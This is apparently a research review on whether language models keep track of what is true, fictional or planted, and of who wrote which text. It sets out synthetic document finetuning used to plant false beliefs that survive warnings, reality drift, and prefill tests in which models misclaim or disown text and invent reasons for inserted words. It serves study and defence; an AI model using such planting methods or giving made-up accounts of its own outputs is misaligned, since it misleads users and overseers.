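| The office tested its alarm on the eleventh Monday | A dated recording from that morning | Yes, if a microphone was on and somebody kept the recording |
| The old bridge collapsed on 3 March | A recording or report from that night | Partly: a later visit shows that the bridge is down, but perhaps not when it fell |
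| A company went bankrupt in March | The court's register | Hardly, since the event is a legal act recorded in writing |
| A stranger was born on 8 June | A birth certificate | No |

Experience helps a system most with claims about the present and claims it can test for itself, and least with other people's past, which users often ask about. Almost everyone alive today learned of the first Moon landing from other people's words or pictures, and a robot that started exploring the world this year would have to learn of it the same way.

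Sensors do have an advantage over ordinary text when they run without a break. If the microphone was working all morning and recorded no alarm, the office didn't test the alarm (or the alarm was broken). The recording is a complete record of a small part of the world, so it can help show that something didn't happen, but only if somebody keeps it. Training a model on the sound alone would lose what happened on that particular Monday, just as consolidating episodes into the weights loses the details of each episode.

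Tools can provide much of the same evidence without a body. For example, a program can run Ruby code or query a court's register. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard such tools as provisional because the tools leave the transformer unchanged. But they accept that retrieval can correct factual errors, which would include an error about whether a company went bankrupt. Kalai and colleagues raise the more practical objection that the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

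A system could learn from the consequences of its mistakes instead of from that grading. Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where mistakes have consequences. But what a system learns would depend on how heavily its mistakes are penalised. If a correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). A wrong method name delays a programming agent by a second or two, so *c* might be 0.1, and the agent should guess whenever its chance of being right is above about 9 per cent and let Ruby report any error. An invented bankruptcy in a credit report might lose 9 points, which raises the threshold to 90 per cent. An agent that learned mostly from minor mistakes could become a confident guesser, and would need some way to recognise when a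 wrong answer would be more serious.

Many false claims about the past have no consequences for the system that makes them. A reader who accepts a wrong birthday may not discover the mistake for years, and is then unlikely to report it to the developer.

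## Whether training separates what was said from what was the case

Corrections, fact-checks and encyclopedia articles that call Hogwarts a fictional school already supply some of the labelled falsehoods that Karbasi and colleagues' detector needs. Their theorem assumes that the detector uses each label, but a label is only more text for a language model to predict during training. The model might learn the claim without learning that it was labelled false.

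People who think that current models need only better training expect a model to learn whether a claim is fact, fiction or falsehood along with the claim itself. Their opponents think that repetition alone leads a model to treat a claim as true. On that view, every appearance of "the bridge collapsed" makes those words more probable, whether they come from a news report or from a denial. If so, more careful text would help little, and developers would have to change how training updates the weights.

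Harry Mayne and colleagues introduced the name Negation Neglect for this loss of the label in a 2026 paper. Some months earlier, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had tested much the same thing in *Believe It or Not* by training a model on documents openly marked as false.

### Planting a false claim

Slocum and colleagues' method is called synthetic document finetuning. A language model first writes several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true. It then invents news articles, textbook passages and academic papers from that world, and revises them. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They used 24 claims of four kinds.

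| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

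"Belief" here describes behaviour. The researchers checked whether a model's answers fitted the claim when they asked about it openly, when they set a task that depended on it indirectly, and when they argued against it. One indirect task, for the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), was to write code for a smart oven.

Most of the planted claims passed these tests, except for some of the egregious ones. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, and larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones did.

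Repetition clearly matters, since belief in a false claim typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. A claim was also easier to plant if it already seemed likely. The probability that the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question before this training accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. Paraphrases of a single account worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere.

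Attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made little difference to the results. This is some evidence that models don't learn from context how far to trust a claim, although replacing the technical language with everyday words did weaken belief on some tests.

### A warning at the top of every document

Slocum and colleagues then put a sentence at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and that somebody had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer warning also summarised the false account and identified which parts were untrue. Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

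To test whether the warning was too easy to overlook, the researchers tried a more conspicuous one, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and got the same result. They also put warnings in training conversations, either in the user's question or at the start of the assistant's reply, and these again weakened only the egregious claims.

The model could understand the warnings when they were in its context window. When shown a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it found the disclaimer and recognised the text as false. The same warnings had very little effect when they were in the training data. This is stronger evidence for Negation Neglect than a failure with subtle irony or double negatives would be, because the warnings were easy to interpret.

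In another test, the researchers told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked them to guess what it was. With the simplest version of the training, models sometimes named the planted topic. But they named it about equally often when the researchers said that the information was true. The topic came to mind because it was prominent, and its prominence held no information about whether the claim was true. (Adding web pages to the training, and a short prefix that the loss ignored, nearly removed the effect.)

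### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did find one change that prevented belief. They trained the model on conversations that began with a system prompt containing the false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt during testing, the model did not believe the claims, including the plausible ones.

Neither the conversational format nor the instruction to pretend fully explains this on its own. Conversations without the instruction could plant beliefs about as well as documents did. Putting the instruction at the top of an ordinary document prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially reduced belief on a test where the model chose between the true and false accounts, but such documents still planted some beliefs.

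The researchers suggest that the instruction switches the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the network used for playing roles without affecting the model's ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the model had little left to learn. In a separate experiment without any training, Llama scored well on direct questions when a prompt told it to pretend that a false account was true. If the prompt already makes the desired reply probable, the loss and the changes to the weights are both small. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also gave the model a summary of the false account and still failed to protect it.

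Under either explanation, the result counts against the strongest claim about repetition. The model was trained on the false claims repeatedly, and its weights were adjusted in the usual way, but it did not come to believe the claims when the text around them was changed.

### Whether a planted claim looks true inside the model

Answers alone can't show whether a model has stored a planted claim in the same way as a fact. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on general-knowledge statements and then applied them to the planted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes usually classed the false version as true and the true version as false. They gave similar results when a prompt merely asserted the claim, even though the model abandoned such claims under questioning. Such a probe seems to detect what the model currently treats as true, which isn't always what it will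 defend.

In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not planted. They held out each subject in turn, trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59, and tested it on the one held out. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, so something in the activations still set them apart. But it failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five false versions of earlier events.

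This might mean that the model had kept some record of whether the claims were true. Part of the probe's signal came from patterns that are active on hypothetical scenarios, which would fit that explanation. But the synthetic documents also used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have detected that instead. Even if the model did keep such a record, it had little influence on the answers.

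*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used another instrument, a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. The paper placed a claim in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and counted how many of the lens's top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The table gives the average counts just after the model had processed the claim.

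| Model | Claim | Words of falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained on one false claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |

The original model produced a clear signal that the false claims were false. After training on documents that asserted a claim, the model no longer produced this signal for that claim, and its signal for other false claims was weaker. So the model's signal about whether a claim is true depends at least partly on the documents about that claim in its training, and training on one-sided documents can remove it.

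### Hogwarts and orrenite

These experiments all concern claims that somebody planted. Models do much better with fiction they met during their original training. The same study asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were "real or fictional" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Its measure, called reality separation, is

average *p* for real things − average *p* for fictional things

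where *p* is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of "real" and "fictional". A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no separation at all. The researchers matched each fictional thing with a real one of a similar type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. They used 24 pairs with famous fictional names and 24 with names they had made up, such as the mineral orrenite, which they paired with olivine.

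They gave the test to the original model and to 25 copies of it, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. They also tested their model that accepts claims in a tag, which they had trained on about a thousand claims.

| | Famous fiction: average *p* | Famous fiction: separation | Made-up names: average *p* | Made-up names: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.002 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
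| Trained on one false claim | 0.063 | 0.925 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained on many claims in tags | 0.009 | 0.985 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The score of 0.992 is the best evidence that ordinary training can teach a model whether the things it reads about are real. Familiarity couldn't have produced this score, since Hogwarts and Darth Vader are at least as well known as many of the real things on the list.

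The made-up names are a weaker test, because a model could reject orrenite just for being unfamiliar. The list also has few truly obscure real things, so it can't show whether the model would reject those too.

After training on one false claim, the models gave made-up names a 34 per cent chance of being real on average, though none of those names had appeared in the training. The average for famous fiction was 6 per cent. This gap is partly due to measuring in probabilities rather than odds. When the averages are converted to odds, the odds of "real" rose roughly 30-fold for famous fiction and 65-fold for made-up names. Famous fiction may have stayed low mainly because it started from such a low probability. A general shift towards "real" doesn't explain these increases, since the average for the real things matched with famous fiction fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.988.

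### How far the damage spreads

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found greater damage, which they named reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. Such documents invent companies, products and people as background. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 53 per cent, up from 3 per cent, although neither had anything to do with the training.

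A model may therefore lose track of whether a name is real or fictional even when the name is famous. How far it drifts depends on what the documents contain and how the developer trains on them. When Nutter and colleagues put a fixed tag in front of every document and left the tag out of the loss, the trained model gave "real" an average probability of about 26 per cent for fictional names, compared with 52 per cent without the tag. The tag also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach.

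They also reused five false claims from the Negation Neglect paper. Training on documents about these claims raised belief in them from 9.8 to 92.8 on a 100-point scale and lowered the separation between real and made-up names from 87.3 to 67.4.

Nutter and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations for unrelated true and false statements, then applied them to statements that various things exist. The gap between real and made-up things narrowed here too, but mostly because the figure for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while the figure for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. The model's answers suggested that it had become too ready to believe in unreal things, whereas the probes suggested that it had become less sure of real ones.

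### When the fiction is in the prompt

A model that knows a story is fictional should be able to read it without changing its other beliefs. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in 21 open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 100 statements to treat as true, then asked whether a claim about the real world was true, false or neither. In one condition, the statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." In others, the statements used invented words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

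The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted before but no longer accepts. The table gives the median across models.

| Statements placed before the question | Locations of cities | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known fiction, all statements | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only what is true in the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of real names | 51% | 49% |
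| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of fictional names | 53% | 67% |

Familiar fiction affected the models less than invented statements did, as we would expect if they represent Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and keep it separate from real geography. Still, a median retraction rate of 17 to 34 per cent is high for statements that have no bearing on where Surat is, so the separation was far from complete.

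The study doesn't directly test whether models can tell fiction from fact, because the models are never asked whether Bikini Bottom is real. The difference could also arise because a page of unknown place names makes models more likely to answer "neither true nor false" to whatever comes next, which the study counts as a retraction. Dies and colleagues matched the spelling patterns of the invented statements to those of the other groups, which rules out some simple explanations but not this one.

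They also retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, without changing the language model. In every subject, fewer than 8 per cent of the true statements were then no longer classified as true. Evidently, the line between true and untrue statements can be drawn in several places in the activations without excluding many real facts, while the models' answers were much easier to disturb.

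One of their side results shows why familiarity is a poor guide to whether a statement is true, false or fictional. They ranked the groups of statements by the probability the models gave the key words. True statements came first, followed by false statements about real things, statements that are true in a story, fiction as a whole, and invented statements. By this measure, a sentence that puts an Indonesian city in the Dominican Republic is typically more familiar than one that puts Bikini Bottom in the Pacific.

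### Why a famous fiction keeps its standing

Models learn that Hogwarts is fictional, but they don't learn that a claim is false from 40,000 planted documents that carry a plain warning. The most likely explanation is that, besides the Harry Potter novels, the web has reviews, interviews with the author, film listings and encyclopedia articles, and many of these contain sentences that a model can predict well only if it has learned that Hogwarts is fictional. In the planted documents, the warning comes first and nothing after it depends on it, because the rest of the text reads exactly as it would if the claim were true.

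A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's tendency to assert a claim is

*s* = *a* + *b*

where *a* always applies and *b* applies only when the warning is present. The probability of asserting the claim is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If every training document has the warning, the slope of the loss is the same for *a* and *b*, so each training step raises them equally. Say that *b* starts at 0 and training continues until *s* reaches 4, a probability of 98 per cent. Somebody then asks about the claim without giving any warning, so that only *a* applies.

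| | Before training | After training without warnings | After training with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim (*a* starts at −1) | 27% | 98% | 82% |
| Egregious claim (*a* starts at −12) | under 0.001% | 98% | 2% |

For the plausible claim, *s* has to rise by 5, so *a* rises by 2.5 and ends at 1.5. For the egregious claim, *s* has to rise by 16, so *a* rises by 8 but ends at only −4. The warning therefore protects against the egregious claim and hardly at all against the plausible one, which is the pattern Slocum and colleagues found. A real network has billions of weights and needn't divide the change equally, so the calculation shows only that this pattern can arise without any special failure to process the word "false".

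It also suggests a remedy. If the training text included documents that denied the claim and did not carry the warning, they would bring *a* back down, and *b* alone would have to account for the assertions. Reviews and encyclopedia articles have much the same effect for Hogwarts.

The study with tagged claims offers some support. When its researchers trained only on tagged documents, belief carried over to prompts without the tag, where the model scored 0.56 on a test of belief. They also trained on ordinary questions, some with no tag and some with an irrelevant one, answered as the original model would have answered them. They report that this keeps the model unchanged when the prompt supplies no claim. The added examples showed the model how to behave when the tag was absent, without denying anything.

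The instruction to pretend also fits. If it already makes *b* equal to 5, then *s* is 4 for the plausible claim before training starts, and training does not need to change *a*.

This account predicts that models will do worst with falsehoods that many people repeat and few people identify as false. Models should not mistake Hogwarts for a real school, because so many people write about it as fiction. But a false rumour about a small company may appear on a hundred websites with no correction, or with one that most of the copies lack. The false memory of a seahorse emoji was probably another such case until articles about it began to accumulate.

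### Finetuning as a stand-in for pretraining

Nearly all the evidence for Negation Neglect described here comes from finetuning, the further training of an already trained model. Pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge, differs in several ways that could matter.

Finetuning concentrates a claim far more than pretraining does. Forty thousand documents of 500 tokens each contain 20 million tokens about one claim, and they made up half of the finetuning documents. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, they would be two millionths of the text. The planted documents also agree with one another, while the web is seldom so consistent about anything false. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency between documents and direct statement of the claim strengthened belief far more than realism did. Finetuning also comes last, which may give its content an advantage, since activations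 carry some trace of how recently a name appeared in training.

Nutter and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They started with the base version of Qwen3-14B, before any assistant training, and trained it on a mixture of synthetic documents about animal welfare and ordinary text, then on 200,000 examples of assistant training. They compared this model with one that received the assistant training before the documents, and with a control that was not trained on the documents.

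Whether the documents came first or last, the models gave the documents' invented names a 94 to 95 per cent chance of being real, compared with 53 per cent in the control. But reality drift almost disappeared when the documents came first. Unrelated made-up names then ended only 5 points above the control, whereas they reached 61 per cent when the documents came last. So the fall in separation to 0.620 in the "real or fictional" test, and the strange result for Harry Potter, probably overstate the effect of pretraining on the same text.

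The planting itself can't be dismissed in the same way, because it was just as strong in the more realistic order. The comparison doesn't show the effect of a warning, since the researchers did not vary whether the documents had one. They also used a small fraction of the assistant training that commercial developers use, and the comparison covers one set of documents. The documents influenced behaviour less when they came first (46 on a scale of 100, against 66 when they came last and 29 in the control), so longer assistant training might weaken that influence further.

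They also propose a cheaper approximation, called grafting. A developer trains a set of weight changes on the early model and adds them to the finished one:

*w*(grafted) = *w*(finished) + Δ

where Δ is the change that the documents produced in the early model. In Qwen3-14B, grafting planted the five claims from the Negation Neglect paper somewhat less strongly than direct finetuning did (81.8 against 92.8) but avoided 73 per cent of the reality drift. That makes it a better stand-in for pretraining than ordinary finetuning, though not a perfect one. In the comparison with assistant training in both orders, it avoided only about a third of the drift.

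If the same changes to the weights plant a claim in both cases but do much less harm when a developer computes them on the early model, as in grafting, then believing the claim and losing track of what is real are at least partly separate effects. So a model could learn something false from its text without becoming generally credulous.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The deciding experiment would put labelled falsehoods into pretraining, or into the stage just before assistant training, and vary the labels. A developer could invent 1,000 events as plausible as real ones, divide them at random into five groups of 200, and train one model on all five groups rather than a separate model on each. After ordinary assistant training, the developer would ask the model about each event without any warning.

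| What the training text contains | Belief if models learn a claim with its standing | Belief if repetition alone breeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the event | Low | Low |
| Documents that assert it | High | High |
| The same documents, each with a warning at the top | Low | High |
| The same documents with warnings, plus separate articles that deny the event | Low | High, perhaps higher, since the denials repeat the claim |
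| A novel that contains the event, plus reviews that treat it as fiction | Low | High |

Half the events in each group might appear in ten documents each and the other half in a thousand, to show whether the labels fail only when an event appears in many documents. The test should also include obscure real events, which the "real or fictional" list mostly lacked. With 200 events in a group, a difference between 10 and 50 per cent belief would be about ten times its standard error, which is enough to establish the main result.

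If the explanation from Hogwarts is correct, the result would match neither column exactly. Belief would be high for events with only a warning at the top, and low for those with separate denials or reviews. Developers could then keep the current training method and add documents to the training text that require the model to predict a claim's standing.

If belief stayed high in all the groups that mention the event, a second run should leave the false passages out of the loss, as the LMLM does with the values it looks up. The model would still read those passages as context for the denials. If belief fell only in this second run, the critics would be right that how training updates the weights has to change.

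## Whether models can tell what they said from what they were told

A model can learn a claim in training without retaining its label, but it should find it easier to track who said what in a conversation, because the exact words and speaker markers remain available while the conversation fits in the context window. On one view, attention can look up who said what. On the opposing view, mistakes will increase as the conversation grows, because attention has to find one line among many similar ones and the model then has to use that line correctly.

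Mistakes of this kind can compound. If a model guesses that a company went bankrupt and later attributes that claim to the user, it will treat its own guess as evidence.

### Who supplied the second word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a psychological test used on people. In some trials, the model receives a pair of words, such as "thread" and "needle", and repeats the second. In others, it receives "thread" and a blank, and makes up the second word. It must then judge whether the second word was supplied ("external") or made up ("internal"). The pairs came from the kind of word list that makes people falsely remember hearing a word, such as "needle", that was not on the list.

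The researchers tested six open models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, in two sizes (12 and 27 billion weights), each with and without training that prepares a model to run on less precise numbers. The others were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4 16×17B, which uses only part of its network for each token.

In the first experiment, with 3,456 trials, the question about the source came straight after the pair. Every model identified its own words perfectly, but this is a weak result because the blank was still close by and a model that always answered "internal" would have done just as well.

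Models had more trouble with supplied words, mainly because some failed to copy them, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. When the whole task had to fit in one reply, the smallest Gemma wrote a different word in 63.2 per cent of these trials. If it then answered "internal", the researchers counted an error, although the word it had written was in a sense its own.

Spreading the task over four turns reduced that model's copying failures to 10.4 per cent, but its judgments about the source got worse. It identified the source of all 53 words it had copied correctly in the one-reply version, but only 53.5 per cent of the 129 it had copied correctly in the four-turn version. Llama 3.3 improved, from identifying the source of 94.4 per cent of all supplied words to 100 per cent. So accurate copying helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment about the source.

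### The same question after a delay

The second experiment separated study from test. A model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them with blanks. It then received only the first word of each pair and had to identify where the second had come from. In half the runs, every new message began with feedback on the previous answer. The 4,800 runs produced 72,000 judgments. The table gives the percentage correct across the six models, and the last column averages the results for the two kinds of word.

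| | Model's own words | Supplied words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5 | 76.3 | 57.4 |
| With feedback | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| All runs | 47.6 | 66.4 | 57.0 |

Ranjan and colleagues relate the advantage for supplied words to the source monitoring framework, in which perceived events leave richer memory traces than imagined ones. A preference for the answer "external" is a simpler explanation. A model that always gave that answer would score 0 on its own words and 100 on supplied ones, and one version of Gemma came close. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it got all of its own words wrong. Feedback removed the preference but left the average score almost unchanged.

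The measure d′ corrects for such preferences, and without feedback it was near zero for most of the models. Llama 3.3 was the exception, scoring 2.01 in the short runs and 1.62 in the long ones. Its short-run score is better than it looks, because even a perfect short run would score only about 2.8. Each short run had only five words of each kind, and the researchers used a standard correction that keeps perfect scores from becoming infinite.

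Copying failures don't explain the poor results here. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 79.1 per cent of the supplied words they had copied and 67.9 per cent of those they had not. With feedback, the figures were 53.4 per cent for the copied words and 58.8 per cent for the others.

### Feedback that contained the answer

Most models gained little from the feedback, even though it described the source of most words in plain language. After a supplied word, the next message labeled the last pair a "perceived trial type", and the messages about made-up words had a similar form. The transcript also contained the original blank or word.

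In the short runs with feedback, the smallest Gemma had a d′ of −0.95, so it tended to call its own words external and supplied words internal. A model with no information about the source would score about zero, so Gemma had some information but attached the wrong answer to it. Each description arrived in the same message as the *next* pair, and Gemma may have applied it to that pair instead. This mistake could explain only part of the result. With five pairs of each kind in random order, a model that always applied the description to the wrong pair would be wrong only about five times in nine, while a d′ of −0.95 corresponds to errors in roughly two cases out of three.

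Feedback also nearly quadrupled the odds of a copying failure in the short runs. The extra text may have distracted the models from a task that required them only to repeat a word.

Asking the models how sure they were would not have exposed the errors. On a six-point scale, average confidence differed by 0.001 points between right and wrong answers overall. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower for them with feedback. In the short runs, feedback raised Llama 3.3's accuracy to a d′ of 2.28, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. That AUC combines the two kinds of word, though, and Llama's confidence differed between them. For supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence a better indicator of whether it was right.

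### Whether the software cut off the beginning

Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in a program called Ollama and left the context length at its default. If the transcript exceeded that limit, a model might have had to judge pairs it could no longer read. The study pairs were the oldest messages in the transcript, and according to the FAUN.dev tutorial *Silent Truncation*, Ollama drops the oldest messages first and gives no ordinary warning.

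Ollama's default context length rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens in version 0.6.7, according to tidely's *ollama*, a note on a code change in another program. Ollama's *Context length* now gives three defaults, from about 4,000 tokens on graphics processors with little memory to 256,000 on those with at least 48 gibibytes, while Ollama's FAQ still gives 4,096. The study doesn't specify the version or the memory, but it includes the prompts, some abbreviated, so the length of the transcripts can be roughly estimated.

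| Type of run | Estimated tokens | Limit of 2,048 | Limit of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no feedback | 1,700 | Probably fits | Fits |
| Long, no feedback | 2,500 | Too long | Fits |
| Short, with feedback | 3,700 | Too long | Probably fits |
| Long, with feedback | 6,500 | Too long | Too long |

With the largest default, nothing would be missing. With 4,096 tokens, the long runs with feedback would lose many of their study pairs, so their results need checking before anyone treats them as memory failures. Truncation could explain why Llama 4 improved steadily during the short runs with feedback but declined sharply during the long ones.

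The short runs without feedback probably fit under any of these limits, so truncation is a poor explanation for their results. Most models also had a d′ near zero in those runs, while Llama 3.3 did well. The main finding therefore holds, at least for these models. But all six date from the spring of 2025 or earlier, and the test used only word pairs.

The researchers suggest that performance depends on how much of a network is active at once, since Llama 4 has the most weights in total but did no better than much smaller models. But only one of the six models clearly succeeded, and the models also differed in training, so size is only one possible explanation.

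### Tulving's tests on an early model

Two papers from 2024 had already applied experiments by Endel Tulving, the psychologist who distinguished episodic from semantic memory, to a small open model, Mistral 7B. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave the model a list of 48 words and asked whether particular words were on it. When each question included the list, the model made no mistakes. When the list appeared only at the start of the chat, the model answered yes for 46 per cent of the listed words and between 41 and 50 per cent of the unlisted ones. People in Tulving's delayed test recognised 71 per cent of the listed words and wrongly accepted 15 to 20 per cent of the others.

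The model also failed every delayed question about a word's position in the list, and in one run it answered only with names of fruit. Chauvet suggests that associations from pretraining overwhelmed the memory of the list. The results would look much the same if the software had dropped the list from the context window.

The second study (Chauvet 2024, in *Memory Traces*) paired each word with a related or rhyming one and tested recall with new hints. Of the words learned with a related partner, the model recalled 49 per cent when the hint was a related word and only 11 per cent when it was a rhyme, while people recalled 52 and 45 per cent. Many of the model's errors were words that were closely related to the hint but had never been on the list. Chauvet concluded that such models have little or no ability to identify the source of what they remember, although neither test measured this directly.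 Ranjan and colleagues did test it directly, and Llama 3.3's results show that Chauvet's conclusion was too broad.

### A blurred sense of when

A model could also work out who introduced a claim from the order of events. If the user mentioned the bankruptcy before the model did, the model was presumably repeating it. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for order in people and models, using Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Ninety-seven people who had finished the book within the past 30 days saw pairs of 50-word passages and were asked which came first. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, answered the same kind of question with the whole novel in their context windows.

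People did little better than chance when the passages were close together and improved as the distance grew. The models showed the same pattern and reached at least 70 per cent accuracy for passages far apart. They recovered the order only approximately, like someone who read the book weeks ago, which is odd because their context windows held the full text in its exact order.

The plot could have provided clues, since a murder comes before its solution. Pink and colleagues therefore shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well as before, so they must have had some other way to judge when a passage appeared. (The result also makes it unlikely that they relied on having seen the novel in training.)

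To find it, the researchers looked for directions in each attention head's output that put passages in order. They fitted these directions on a list of 60,000 random nouns, so that no plot could reveal the order, and checked them on shuffled versions of the novel and a transcript of the House of Commons. In each model, one head stood out. When a passage reappears in the question, this head attends back to where the passage first appeared and retrieves a signal of that position.

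They then removed that signal while the model read the passages in the question. If *o* is the head's output and *w* the direction, of length 1, the new output is

*o*(new) = *o* − (*o* · *w*)*w*

If the output is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), removing the part of the output along that direction leaves (0, 4). This removal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, to near chance on average. In the smaller model, no other head had such an effect. Making the signal 1.75 times as strong, which would turn (3, 4) into (5.25, 4), raised that model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

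Training seems to have produced the signal, which was almost absent from a network with random weights. The signal also persisted in the smaller model when the researchers switched off the explicit information about each token's position that most transformers receive, so there it was not just a copy of that information. Smaller experiments found a similar head in Mistral and Qwen models.

So a transformer can learn to retrieve part of a past episode's context, not just recognize that a passage is familiar. The signal is least useful at short distances, where it would often be needed in a conversation, because a claim and the reply that repeats it are usually close together. It also carries no information about the speaker. The study didn't look for a head that retrieves who said something, but the same method could find one and test whether a model's judgments depend on it.

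### Words placed in the model's mouth

In the tests so far, the model had written everything marked as its reply. Developers can also write part of a reply themselves and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. The role marker is then wrong for the inserted text, and a model that relied only on the marker would identify every inserted word as its own.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether Claude models can tell their own answers from words inserted by someone else. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether the model had meant to say that word. The model typically said it was an accident.

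A model might disown an inserted word by working out afresh what it would have said, or by checking what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test of this, in which researchers added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model read the original sentence. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. The effect required the right word and the right timing; adding the pattern after the inserted reply didn't produce it. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

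This is good evidence that the answer depends on activations from before the reply, but weaker evidence for a stored intention, because adding "bread" while the model reads the sentence also changes what it would use to work out a likely answer afresh. The researchers checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but they acknowledge a range of possibilities between recalling a stored intention and working out the answer afresh.

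Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied newer models and less obvious insertions, but did not repeat the step of adding patterns to the activations. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice as part of the model's reasoning, as about the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn.

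When asked whether any of the earlier text was inserted, and limited to a one-word answer without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on the type, and never identified its own text as inserted. The rate was lowest for complete earlier turns, the type most like an ordinary transcript. Under the most favourable conditions, the model detected 95 per cent of insertions in its reasoning, so its answers to the usual question clearly understated its ability.

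In 28 per cent of cases with an invented earlier turn, the model returned to its original preference without identifying the insertion. With an inserted opening, it more often did the reverse, identifying the text as foreign but going along with it anyway in 28 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they went along with it.

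In longer transcripts of software work, models sometimes claimed or disowned text for poor reasons. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. The testing software had also left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Removing them changed the results considerably, so a model with a high detection rate on such a test may only have noticed the tags.

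### What the activations cannot record

A reader of the LessWrong post on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* asked how a model could consult an earlier intention, given that it produces each turn separately. The program running the model either keeps the activations for the earlier text or recomputes them from the same words. Just before each word of a reply, those activations contain information about what the model was likely to say next.

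They don't contain the choice itself. The network produces probabilities, and a separate step usually picks a word at random in proportion to them. If somebody inserts the same word in the same place, the later activations are the same too, apart from rounding. So a model that sees only the finished text can't do better than compare how likely it was to write that text with how likely someone else was:

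odds that it is the model's own = earlier odds × *p*(text | model) / *p*(text | other writer)

Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and the reply to "thread" is a single word.

| Word in the reply | Probability from the model | Probability from the other writer | Odds that the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread", from someone picking random words | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 to 100 |
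| "needle", from someone picking random words | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 5,000 to 1 |
| "needle", from someone answering the same question | 0.50 | 0.40 | 5 to 4 |

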